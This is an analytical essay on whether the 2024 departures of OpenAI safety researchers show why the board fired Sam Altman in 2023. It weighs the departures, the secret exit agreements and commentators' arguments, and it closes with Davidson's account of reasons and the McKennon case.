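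Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026) judged his testimony favorable to OpenAI, mainly because he denied having promised Musk that it would remain a nonprofit. But he also stood by his accusation that Altman had shown a pattern of lying, which was bad for the company his fortune depended on. That accusation went against his own interest, so it is more credible than his account of why he left. Money also doesn't always seem to decide what he does. He turned down $6 million a year from Google to help start OpenAI, and he testified that on the weekend after the firing he was not worried about losing his equity.

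### The other three directors

If Sutskever left over safety and had voted to fire Altman for the same reason, his motive would help explain the firing, because three of six is not a majority and the board needed all four votes. It would not explain why Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted as they did. None of them worked for OpenAI, so none could join the 2024 departures. D'Angelo kept his board seat while the safety researchers were leaving, and anyone who counts Sutskever's exit as evidence of a safety motive should be willing to count D'Angelo's decision to stay as evidence against one.

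Sutskever wasn't close to his fellow directors Toner and McCauley either. He testified that he had not often interacted with them in 2023. He thought that Toner's paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. At one point he supported removing her from the board, but a few weeks later he voted with her and McCauley to fire Altman.

Sutskever and the other directors disagreed again over the weekend after the firing, when they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about it and recalled that the others were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that such an outcome would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever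 said his own answer at the time was "definitely" no. This is his account, and OpenAI, which Toner had helped to throw into crisis, was probably paying his lawyers. But his conduct at the time supports it, because he broke with the other directors on the Monday to save OpenAI.

Toner testified that the firing had "no one single cause" but followed "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever's reasons for leaving OpenAI six months after she did have no bearing on whether she was right about Altman or frank about her own motives.

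## Who else left in 2024, and what were they free to say?

Sutskever and Leike received most of the attention in 2024, but people who reinterpreted Altman's firing also pointed to how many others left. Those who left gave different reasons, and some gave none. Until late May 2024, former employees who criticized OpenAI risked losing equity that was probably worth millions of dollars.

### Eleven departures

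Besides Sutskever and Leike, at least eleven people prominent in OpenAI's research, safety or policy work left between February and November 2024. Nine resigned, and OpenAI dismissed two.

| Left in 2024 | Who | Reason given | Next | Mentioned the 2023 firing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | William Saunders, Superalignment researcher | Lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI | Campaigned for whistleblower protections | Not as a reason |
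| April | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly when AGI arrived | Founded a forecasting nonprofit | Yes, the change of board "sort of sealed the deal" |
| April | Cullen O'Keefe, policy researcher | None in public | Institute for Law & AI | No |
| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Superalignment researcher | OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak; he disputes its account | Founded an investment firm | Said OpenAI asked what he did during the crisis |
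| April | Pavel Izmailov, researcher | OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak | Later Anthropic | No |
| August | John Schulman, co-founder | Wanted to focus on alignment and hands-on research | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab | No |
| September | Mira Murati, chief technology officer | Wanted time to explore | Founded Thinking Machines Lab | Not as a reason |
| September | Bob McGrew, chief research officer | Wanted a break | None announced at the time | No |
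| October | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish | Nonprofit policy research | No |
| November | Lilian Weng, head of safety research | Wanted something new after seven years | Thinking Machines Lab | No |
| November | Rosie Campbell, policy researcher | Saw no place at OpenAI for her kind of work | A break before choosing a new role | Yes, in court: the new board worried her |

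Saunders, Kokotajlo and Campbell left over how OpenAI was handling the risks of AGI. Kokotajlo, the bluntest of the three, went public with his complaints in June 2024, along with other current and former employees. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him as saying that the company's staff were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI.

Schulman is harder to classify. He told colleagues he wanted to concentrate on alignment and he went to Anthropic, so *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) counts him with Sutskever as a co-founder who left to focus on safe AI. But he also wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to alignment research, which was nearly the opposite of what Leike had said three months earlier. He had also helped to launch ChatGPT, as Fortune (2024)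 noted when he left, so he doesn't fit neatly into a safety camp that opposed the product teams. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months before joining Murati's company.

Murati, McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, all announced on 25 September that they were leaving. *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Altman described the changes as amicable and uncoordinated but admitted that they were abrupt. None of the three cited safety. Meyer nevertheless included Murati's exit in a series of resignations, many of them "explicitly or likely related" to OpenAI's changing attitude to safety. He had some grounds for this, because Fortune had reported that she often had to settle arguments between cautious researchers and the commercial team, and that staff got nine days to test the safety of a new model, GPT-4o, before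 its launch. But she could have tired of settling such arguments without siding with the cautious researchers. Kahn's sources had named both Murati and McGrew among the people who turned down the Superalignment team's requests for compute, so it is odd to count their exits as protests on that team's behalf.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, so their exits can't show that they had lost confidence in the company. The Information, which broke the news, described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said that a company lawyer had asked him about his loyalty and his activities during the board crisis. If he is right, OpenAI's managers were still thinking about Altman's firing when they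 dismissed him. But he has a personal stake in the dispute, and even his account covers only what managers did after Altman's firing, not why the directors had voted for it.

### Kokotajlo's count

The most widely repeated number about the departures came from Kokotajlo. He told Goldman in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. She doesn't explain in her article how he arrived at either figure. He had left in April, so he presumably learned of later exits from public announcements and friends still at the company.

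Kokotajlo's count is plausible, because the publicly known departures come to about the number he described. Goldman named eight people who had recently left, including Schulman, Todor Markov, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Adding Sutskever, Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo himself makes twelve, and adding Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, who were dismissed, makes fourteen, the same as the drop Kokotajlo described. The exact match may be luck, because he may not have counted the dismissals, and O'Keefe would be a fifteenth if governance researchers belong in the total.

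Kokotajlo was talking about people who worked on the long-term risks of AGI, but journalists soon applied his figure more broadly. A month after he gave it, Hetzner wrote that half of OpenAI's "AI safety staff" had left, and Meyer wrote that about half of its "safety-focused staff" had. Read literally, those phrases include the people who keep ChatGPT from helping users do harm. According to Leike, more than a hundred people were working on aligning OpenAI's current models in mid-2023. If we add a hundred to Kokotajlo's 30, the fourteen departures are about a tenth of the total, not half.

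Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". He suspected that most of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and was not ready for what would follow. Individual resignations over several months are better evidence of a real problem than a walkout would be, because in a walkout some people follow their friends. But these people worked together and read the same news, so their decisions weren't fully independent.

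About sixteen people stayed, and Kokotajlo said some of them had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Those who stayed may have been content, or thought they could do more good inside. Kokotajlo didn't say how many other researchers left in the same months, so we can't tell from his numbers whether AGI safety staff were leaving unusually fast. OpenAI did not dispute his numbers in its reply to Fortune. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

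Of the people in the table, Kokotajlo connected his resignation most directly with the firing. He told Goldman that his worries about the company's culture began before November 2023, that he was already thinking of leaving, and that after the old directors lost their seats "there was no turning back". So his account is evidence of safety worries among the staff before the vote. But he said he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes, so he can't tell us whether the directors shared those worries.

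### The end of the AGI Readiness team

Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He had led its policy research and then its AGI Readiness team. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming program, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. They also produced the company's first system cards, the reports on a model's risks that OpenAI publishes with the model. His last job was to advise the executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI.

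He concluded that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". That line made headlines, but he added that OpenAI's leaders would not find it controversial, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and declined to rank them. He had no time for research he thought important, and OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He wanted to be, and to appear, less biased. He had also told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had complained of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI and of the communications and lobbying staff's growing influence over what could be published. Brundage was far friendlier to the company, thought some limits were reasonable, and had helped write several versions of the rules.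 The limits had probably become tighter, since both he and Kokotajlo, an angry former employee, reported that they had.

Meyer suggests a more ordinary motive. OpenAI had been hiring senior policy people with government experience, and Brundage's job had shrunk as they arrived. His economic research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, was moving to a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Meyer wondered whether that finally prompted him to leave. In his post, Brundage doesn't present the move as a grievance, but he says the group had been part of AGI Readiness "until recently", so he may have lost it before he decided to go.

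When Brundage left, OpenAI distributed the rest of his AGI Readiness team among other teams, and he arranged for some of its projects to go to Josh Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. That team lasted until early 2026, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reports that Achiam has since left too. In both May and October 2024, a leader of long-term safety work resigned and OpenAI spread his team across the company instead of replacing him. We can't tell from Brundage's post whether the company would have kept AGI Readiness if he had stayed.

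His mild tone is weak evidence that he was satisfied. He thanked Altman and Jason Kwon, another senior executive, for comments on drafts of the post. OpenAI had offered his next project funding, computing credits and early access to models, and he had not yet decided whether to accept. He was also urging people who cared about safety to work at OpenAI, which would have been awkward in a post attacking the company.

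### Campbell under oath

Campbell worked on Brundage's team and left about a month after him. On 7 May 2026 she testified for Musk's side in his lawsuit. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she had seen OpenAI shift its focus from research toward products while she worked there. She told the jury that OpenAI had said it was dissolving AGI Readiness and that she could look for another job inside the company. She found none that would let her do the work she wanted. She said OpenAI would find it hard to achieve its mission if nobody there did such work. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026) reports her testimony that about half the team left OpenAI rather than take other jobs there.

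Business Insider fairly summarized her departure as "quit over safety", but left out that OpenAI had abolished her team first. People often leave when their jobs disappear, whatever they think of their employer's principles. She objected that OpenAI no longer wanted a dedicated team for this work, and she might well have stayed if it had still wanted one.

Her account is believable because it matches what she wrote at the time. In her farewell message to colleagues, posted online, she said that after Brundage's departure and the end of the team she could not see a place to continue this kind of work, and that some of the shifts "over the last ~year" had unsettled her. She wrote this in November 2024, almost exactly a year after the firing. In court she said she had worried that the directors who joined in its aftermath lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Brundage,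 by contrast, had called recent additions to the board "steps in the right direction". They may have been thinking of different people, since in August 2024 OpenAI had added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security.

Campbell was not a neutral witness. In April 2025 she had joined eleven other former employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, in asking to file a court brief that accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. But some of her testimony was unfavorable to Musk: she told the jury that his company, xAI, probably had an inferior approach to safety. Her testimony is good evidence about why she left, but it adds little about the directors' motives because she was an employee with no part in the decision to fire Altman.

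### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity and asked those who left to sign a release that included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize the company. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained the documents and described them in May 2024. According to Piper's report, as quoted by Futurism, employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the equity they had already earned.

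The agreement was also secret. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's finding that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. So readers of a polite farewell post had no way of knowing that the writer might lose a lot of money for criticizing OpenAI.

OpenAI could also put pressure on people who kept their equity. Its shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so in practice employees could sell them only at sales the company organized. Piper reported that when departing employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI raised the possibility of shutting them out of those sales instead. The documents gave some departing employees only seven days to sign.

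Kokotajlo broke the secrecy around OpenAI's exit agreement by refusing to sign it, apparently the first person to do so. He expected to lose his equity, but he was free to discuss the terms because he had not agreed to them. Piper's first report appeared on 17 May, the day Leike posted his criticisms.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have, and that this was "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". A few days later Piper published more documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity. His signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to believe, but it doesn't prove that he lied, because a busy chief executive may sign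 papers without reading them closely.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release people from existing promises, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. This exception may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees rather than all. The message left OpenAI in control of who could sell shares.

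### What silence is worth

Saunders, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov all left before that message, when the usual exit papers included the promise. If one of them said nothing, we learn almost nothing from their silence, because a contented person and an angry one who wanted to keep their equity would both have stayed quiet. O'Keefe is a partial exception, since he has said he is under no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI. Sutskever posted his warm farewell nine days before the message, so a contract may have given him one more reason to be polite. Leike criticized the company six days before it, so presumably he had not signed or was willing to take the risk.

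Schulman, Murati, McGrew, Brundage, Weng and Campbell all left after the change. They still had reasons to be tactful. For example, they might want to sell their equity, and those starting or joining new companies needed goodwill in a small industry. But the standard agreement can't explain why Murati, McGrew and Weng did not cite safety. Their silence on safety is modest evidence that it was not their main reason for leaving.

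The people who did speak were not typical either. Someone who gives up a large sum to criticize a company probably has an unusually strong complaint, and journalists are keener to interview that person than someone who left for a better offer. Suppose fourteen people leave, seven over safety and seven for ordinary reasons. Five of those who left over safety keep quiet to protect their equity, and the other seven see no point in explaining themselves to the press. The public hears from two people, and both cite safety. Half of the fourteen left over safety, but someone who counts only the people who spoke will conclude that all of them did, and someone who assumes the rest had no safety concerns will conclude that only two did.

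At least one person who had been silent about leaving did turn out to have a grievance. Markov was one of the eight people Goldman named in August 2024, in an article that gave no reason for his exit. He explained his departure the following April, in a sworn declaration accompanying the former employees' brief. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov had concluded from this that Altman was probably also lying about the company's commitment to its charter.

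By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. But much of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, which makes him more credible. His complaint, much like Toner's, was mainly about honesty and secondarily about safety. It concerned what Altman said in May 2024, so it can't have been among the directors' reasons for firing him six months earlier.

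The agreements also affected what the public heard in November 2023. OpenAI had been using them since at least 2019, so many people who left before the firing were already bound by them. Current employees could sign a letter demanding Altman's return without risking their equity, but a former employee who defended the directors by describing their own bad experiences with him could have lost all the equity they had earned.

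## How did commentators use the departures to reinterpret the firing?

By late May 2024, commentators knew about Leike's resignation posts, the secret exit agreements and the growing list of departures, and several reconsidered the firing in light of them. Some concluded that the directors had been right to fire Altman, some that they had acted because of safety concerns, and some both. These are separate claims, since a board can make a good decision for reasons that have little to do with safety, or act on safety concerns and be mistaken.

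Some people had taken the board's side before any safety researcher resigned. Ten days after the firing, Ann Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional*, argued that the directors "made the right choice" and had lost a battle between profits and ethics. In November 2023, it was often the board's critics who said it had acted over AI risk. Khosla, for example, blamed the directors' "religion". Six months later, some of the board's defenders were making much the same claim about its motives in its defense.

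### Salib's argument from costly exits

Peter Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, made the case most fully. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and he published his article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, eight days after Sutskever announced his resignation. He allowed that in November one could perhaps have read the firing as "pure corporate politics", with directors resenting a founder's power. The departures, he wrote, "make that narrative harder to believe". His reasoning has seven steps:

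1. Leike, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe honestly believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic.
2. For people with that belief, OpenAI is arguably the best place in the world to work. It has the best models to study, talented colleagues and immense resources, and an employee there is well placed to sound the alarm.
3. Such people would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work.
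4. They left.
5. So OpenAI has abandoned that commitment.
6. The directors who tried to remove Altman had also cited a lack of trust that he would share safety-relevant information candidly.
7. So the firing was probably more than corporate politics.

Salib spends most of the article defending step 5. He considers whether Superalignment had become obsolete and its leaders were clinging to a division the company no longer needed. He rejects this because Sutskever and Leike were talented enough to move to equally prestigious work at OpenAI on making AI more capable. He also considers whether people inside the company honestly disagreed about how risky AGI is. He answers that a company that regarded its work as an existential threat ten months earlier is "wildly irresponsible" to disband the team. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't rule out honest disagreement as the reason people left.

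Step 3 is too strong. People also leave a job because a better one has come up, and these researchers had excellent alternatives. Leike joined Anthropic less than a week after Salib's article appeared, Schulman followed in August, and Sutskever founded a company and raised billions of dollars. A safety researcher who moves to Anthropic still has advanced models to study, talented colleagues and plenty of compute. The move shows that the researcher now prefers Anthropic, which could be because OpenAI became worse, Anthropic became better, or the researcher fell out with a manager. Salib's reply about obsolescence weakens the step further, because the talent that would have let Sutskever and Leike switch to other work also made it easy for them to leave.

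A weaker version of the argument still holds. Leike wrote in his resignation posts that he had joined because he thought OpenAI "would be the best place in the world to do this research". So he had once agreed with step 2 but had changed his mind by May 2024. He publicly explained what had made OpenAI less attractive to someone who cared about alignment.

Kokotajlo fits Salib's argument better than anyone else, since he didn't join a rival laboratory. He said, according to The Decoder, that the money he gave up would have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. But he gave it up to avoid signing the non-disparagement agreement, and he could have resigned, signed and kept his equity. The sacrifice is therefore better evidence of how much he wanted to be free to criticize OpenAI than of how much he wanted to leave. O'Keefe gave no public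 reason for leaving, so there is no complaint that the cost of leaving could make more credible.

Even if OpenAI had abandoned safety by May 2024, Salib still has to connect that to the firing in November 2023, and he does so in only a few sentences. In its announcement, the board said only that Altman was not consistently candid with it. Salib added the words "safety-relevant" in step 6, so he was assuming part of what he wanted to show. He turned out to be partly right six days after he wrote the article, when Toner said that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, among other things.

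The timing is a bigger problem. Salib's title says that OpenAI *no longer* takes safety seriously, and he thinks the departures may signal "a seismic shift inside OpenAI". But the directors could react only to what they had seen by 17 November. If the shift came in early 2024, when Leike's team was "sailing against the wind", Salib could be right about the company even if the directors fired Altman over something else. He also compares the safety explanation only with a power struggle, and a reader who rejects the power struggle could just as easily accept the candor explanation.

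Salib leans toward both claims about the board but states neither outright. He treats its motive as something beyond politics, and safety is the obvious candidate. He plainly sympathizes with the "safety-focused members" who lost their seats.

### Lost trust and a pattern of exits

Five days before Salib's article, Vox published Sigal Samuel's *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, which explained the same departures differently. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Samuel counted at least five safety-conscious employees who had quit or been pushed out since November. She thought the answer to "What did Ilya see?" had less to do with the technology than with Altman, though people who asked the question were imagining a terrifying technical breakthrough. Her sources said that safety-minded employees had lost faith in him, and one described "trust collapsing bit by bit,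 like dominoes falling one by one". Kokotajlo, speaking under his own name, told Vox that he had hoped OpenAI would behave more responsibly as AGI came closer, and that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

Samuel's reporting supports an argument that the board was right about Altman, which favors the candor explanation for the firing. Employees who had worked under Altman later stopped believing him, as the directors said they had, so the directors' complaint was probably genuine and not a pretext. Concern about safety helps explain why these employees cared so much about trust, but the directors could have cared about it for other reasons. A collapse of trust "bit by bit" is also hard to date, and much of it may have happened after Altman's return.

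Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, relied more on the number of exits. In a post that May, he listed seven safety researchers who had left within six months and compared that number with the Superalignment team's size of about 20. He accepted that the exits of Sutskever and Leike could be explained by "personal fallout" from the fight over the board, or by Sutskever having an exciting project and taking Leike with him. He was more alarmed that so many people had made the sacrifice of leaving. He thought the exit agreements made this worse, because people could no longer assume that somebody would have spoken up if things were bad.

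To show the extent of the loss, Mowshowitz asked three chatbots to name the ten people, past or present, who had mattered most to AGI safety at OpenAI. More than 70 percent of those named had left. This is weak evidence. The lists can't show a wave of departures after the firing, because they included people such as Dario Amodei, who had left years before to co-found Anthropic. A reader asked one of the chatbots the same question about people who had advanced AI's capabilities and found that 60 percent had left. The difference between 70 and 60 percent is one person on a list of ten. Mowshowitz's own list of seven also included Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, whom OpenAI had dismissed.

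Mowshowitz's main conclusion was that OpenAI was unlikely to handle AGI responsibly. He connected the firing with the exit agreements more than with the resignations. He argued that a company that allowed former employees to praise it but never to criticize it was practicing deception, and that this was "important context to the actions of the board". He was claiming that the directors had been right to distrust Altman, not that they had fired him over safety.

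### The former directors and their successors

Toner and McCauley had cast two of the four votes to fire Altman, so they did not need to infer the board's motives from later events. They used the departures to argue for regulation in an Economist essay on 26 May, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024). They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI, it would have been OpenAI, whose board had a mandate to protect the mission. In their experience, this arrangement could not withstand the pressure to make a profit, so they concluded that governments should not leave AI companies to regulate themselves.

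The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) mentions two developments since they left that the former board members also cited as evidence and thought boded ill: Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff. This is a reasonable use of the departures, but it doesn't depend on why the board fired Altman. The argument would be about as strong if the directors had fired him for cheating on his expenses, because it rests on the board's failure to enforce its decision and on the inability of anyone inside the company to then retain the people working on safety.

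They stood by their decision to fire Altman, citing the board's duty to provide independent oversight and, Business Insider reports, statements from senior leaders at the company. They wrote that Altman's behavior had "undermined the board’s oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols", so safety was one of the things they said they could not oversee. They were claiming that the board was right and had acted so that it could do its job. They also had an obvious interest in the subject, since the departures made their decision look better after six months in which many people had called them incompetent.

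Toner gave a fuller account two days later, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). In his introduction, the host, Bilawal Sidhu, described the departures as part of a "steady fallout" from the firing. Toner didn't mention them when she explained why the board had acted.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, began her account years before the firing. She said the directors learned on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The board tried to set up better processes. Then, mostly in October 2023, two executives complained to the directors about how Altman treated people. They said they couldn't trust him and didn't think he could or would change, and they sent screenshots. The directors talked it over for several weeks and told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could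 to stop them.

Toner's dates also make her paper on Anthropic, which the press had emphasized, less important as an explanation for the firing. Altman tried to push her off the board in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about removing him. His attempt may have strengthened their case, but it can't have started their discussions.

Helen Toner said all four directors who fired Altman concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She thus attributed the firing mainly to his lack of candor, with executives' complaints about his management strengthening the case late in the board's deliberations. She came closest to a safety motive when she said the executives didn't think Altman was the right person to lead the company to AGI, but she didn't say whether they considered him reckless, dishonest or a bad manager.

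Toner's testimony changed some minds by itself. Fortune (2024) wrote the next day that Altman had seemed in November 2023 to be the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs", and credited Toner, not the people who had resigned, with correcting that impression.

Taylor and Summers, the new directors who had overseen the WilmerHale review, replied in the Economist at the end of May. The Star reports that they agreed with their predecessors about the need for effective regulation but did not accept their claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

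Taylor and Summers's use of the WilmerHale review doesn't quite answer the former directors. WilmerHale had found that the decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of" concerns about product safety, which is a finding about motive. Taylor and Summers wrote that the review rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing him, which is a judgment about whether the firing was justified. Toner had said that the board couldn't believe Altman, not that a safety concern made firing him necessary.

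Taylor and Summers also argued from later events when they suggested that Altman's frankness with the new directors since November was a reason to doubt that he had misled the old ones. But a chief executive who has lost his job over a charge of not being candid, and then got it back, has every reason to be candid with the next board. Readers could believe Taylor and Summers that the old board had not acted over safety and still doubt their claim that it was wrong.

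### The commentators who thought it was about candor

By early December 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, had concluded that the board fired Altman for the reason it gave, his lack of candor. Most people had dismissed this idea, which Marcus ironically called "a really dopey one". He based his conclusion partly on the terms of Altman's return, under which D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Marcus doubted that Altman would have conceded so much if the complaint had been baseless. He may be right, but Altman also wanted his job back quickly, and giving up a board seat was a small concession, since he regained it the following March.

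Marcus also cited Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, where he was a fellow witness. Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Marcus thought this was only half the truth, and the example does at least predate the firing.

After Toner's podcast, Marcus wrote in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that the board had meant exactly what it said when it called Altman "not consistently candid", and added, "Small wonder that a lot of the safety team left". Salib had used the departures to infer why the board fired Altman, whereas Marcus starts from the claim that Altman was dishonest and uses it to explain both events. His case would therefore be much the same if nobody had resigned. If he is right, the researchers may have left over safety concerns even though the board fired Altman for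 a different reason.

In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus then accused Taylor and Summers of attacking a claim the old board had never made, that an immediate safety problem had prompted the firing. He still considered safety obviously relevant, writing that "if Altman can’t be trusted, safety could become a serious issue".

Other writers saw later events as confirming the charge of dishonesty. In Gizmodo's *Sam Altman’s ‘Inconsistent Candor’ Is Showing*, Zeff connected the board's phrase with doubts that former employees and creative workers were raising about OpenAI's trustworthiness six months after the firing. In *Sam Altman’s greed and dishonesty are finally catching up to him*, from early 2026, Marcus accused Altman of publicly supporting Amodei, the head of Anthropic, while negotiating behind his back. Marcus wrote that "the world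 sees what the board saw", and that the directors had fired Altman over candor "just like they said".

Marcus claims that the board was right and that it acted because Altman had not been candid. If Altman was double-dealing later, it is more likely that he had misled the directors in 2023, but that doesn't show why they fired him. Marcus had also been saying since 2023 that every new fact supported him, and someone who publicly commits to a view that early is likely to notice the facts that fit it.

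Someone can accept that the board fired Altman over his candor and still think it was wrong to. In *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a blogger believes that the directors had lost trust in Altman but doubts that they had good enough reason to. The post quotes an Atlantic report that few people at OpenAI had expected much of ChatGPT. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. So Altman may not have thought the launch worth reporting to the board. The blogger also rejects Toner's statement that Y Combinator had fired Altman, because its co-founder Paul Graham says they only asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Toner was the only named source for the more serious charge, that Altman lied to get her off the board, and nobody had published documents to support it.

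In 2025, after Hagey had published her reporting on the firing, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said in *OpenAI #12* that it confirmed what he had concluded at the time, that the directors fired Altman because he had lied to them and mistreated employees, and that he deserved it. He called the story that safety advocates or effective altruists had tried to destroy OpenAI "a false narrative", spread largely by Altman's allies. Hagey's article opens with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman about such people. Mowshowitz believes the conversation took place but calls it "unrelated to what happened", except that warnings like this may have made Altman suspicious enough to mislead the board and try to remove Toner.

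Several of the offenses Mowshowitz lists nevertheless concern safety reviews. Altman let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the deployment safety board's approval, and did not inform the directors. He also told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go through that board, but the head lawyer denied saying this. Mowshowitz writes that skipping the review "was not crazy", but that lying about the lawyer's opinion was unacceptable. He can therefore include these incidents and still deny that the firing was about safety. But this ranking is his own, and a director who had joined the board to oversee AGI might have been more troubled by the missing reviews than he is.

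He treats the departures as a result of Altman's victory. After Altman regained control, he writes, OpenAI pushed out those who opposed him and was "effectively purged" of most of its strongest alignment researchers. Most of them resigned, so "purged" is a strong word. He disagrees with Salib's claim that the company then abandoned safety. He thinks OpenAI still has many excellent people working on it and has released its models more responsibly than many of its competitors, though less so than Anthropic.

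## When is a later event evidence of an earlier motive?

Someone who says that the 2024 departures vindicated OpenAI's old board could mean any of three things:

- The board's fears about safety were accurate.
- The directors already held those fears in November 2023.
- They fired Altman because of them.

It takes different evidence to show that OpenAI was careless about safety, that the directors feared it was, and that they fired Altman for that reason. OpenAI could have been careless without the directors noticing, or they could have noticed and fired Altman for something else. They could also have fired him over safety and been wrong about the danger. The departures are most useful for showing that fears about safety were accurate, because Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo saw OpenAI's safety work from the inside and said it was going badly. But none of them sat on the board, so their accounts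 are much weaker evidence of what the directors feared, and weaker still of why they voted as they did.

### Having a reason and acting on it

A person can have a good reason to do something, do it, and still not have done it for that reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this distinction central to his account of action in 1963. According to the lecture notes *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, he defined a reason as a favorable attitude toward actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. A director who wanted OpenAI to be more careful, and who believed that removing Altman would make it so, had a reason to fire him. If she also wanted a chief executive she could believe, she had a second reason.

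A director could have had two sincere reasons to fire Altman, either of which would make sense of her vote. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson argued that only causation distinguishes the reason someone acted on from the other reasons they had. The safety explanation is therefore a claim about what caused the directors' votes. Proving that all four worried about AI would not establish that claim, because they might have worried for years but voted because of something they learned in October.

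American courts often have to decide why an employer dismissed someone, and one case shows the limits of later discoveries as evidence. Christine McKennon had worked for the Nashville Banner, a newspaper publisher, for about 30 years when it dismissed her at age 62. She sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit, she admitted under oath that she had copied confidential financial documents and taken them home, and the company argued that it would have dismissed her for that anyway. Two lower courts accepted this as a complete defense. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co* (1995), reasoning that the employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have".

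OpenAI's directors were even less able to act on the 2024 departures than McKennon's employer was to act on her copying of documents. She had copied them before she lost her job, whereas the departures had not happened when the directors voted.

The justices still took account of what the Banner had discovered. They ruled that a court should not normally make a company take back someone it would lawfully dismiss again. McKennon's copying therefore affected what she could recover, although it was not why the Banner had dismissed her. The 2024 departures can similarly affect our view of whether OpenAI's directors were right to remove Altman, even though they happened too late to be a reason for his removal.

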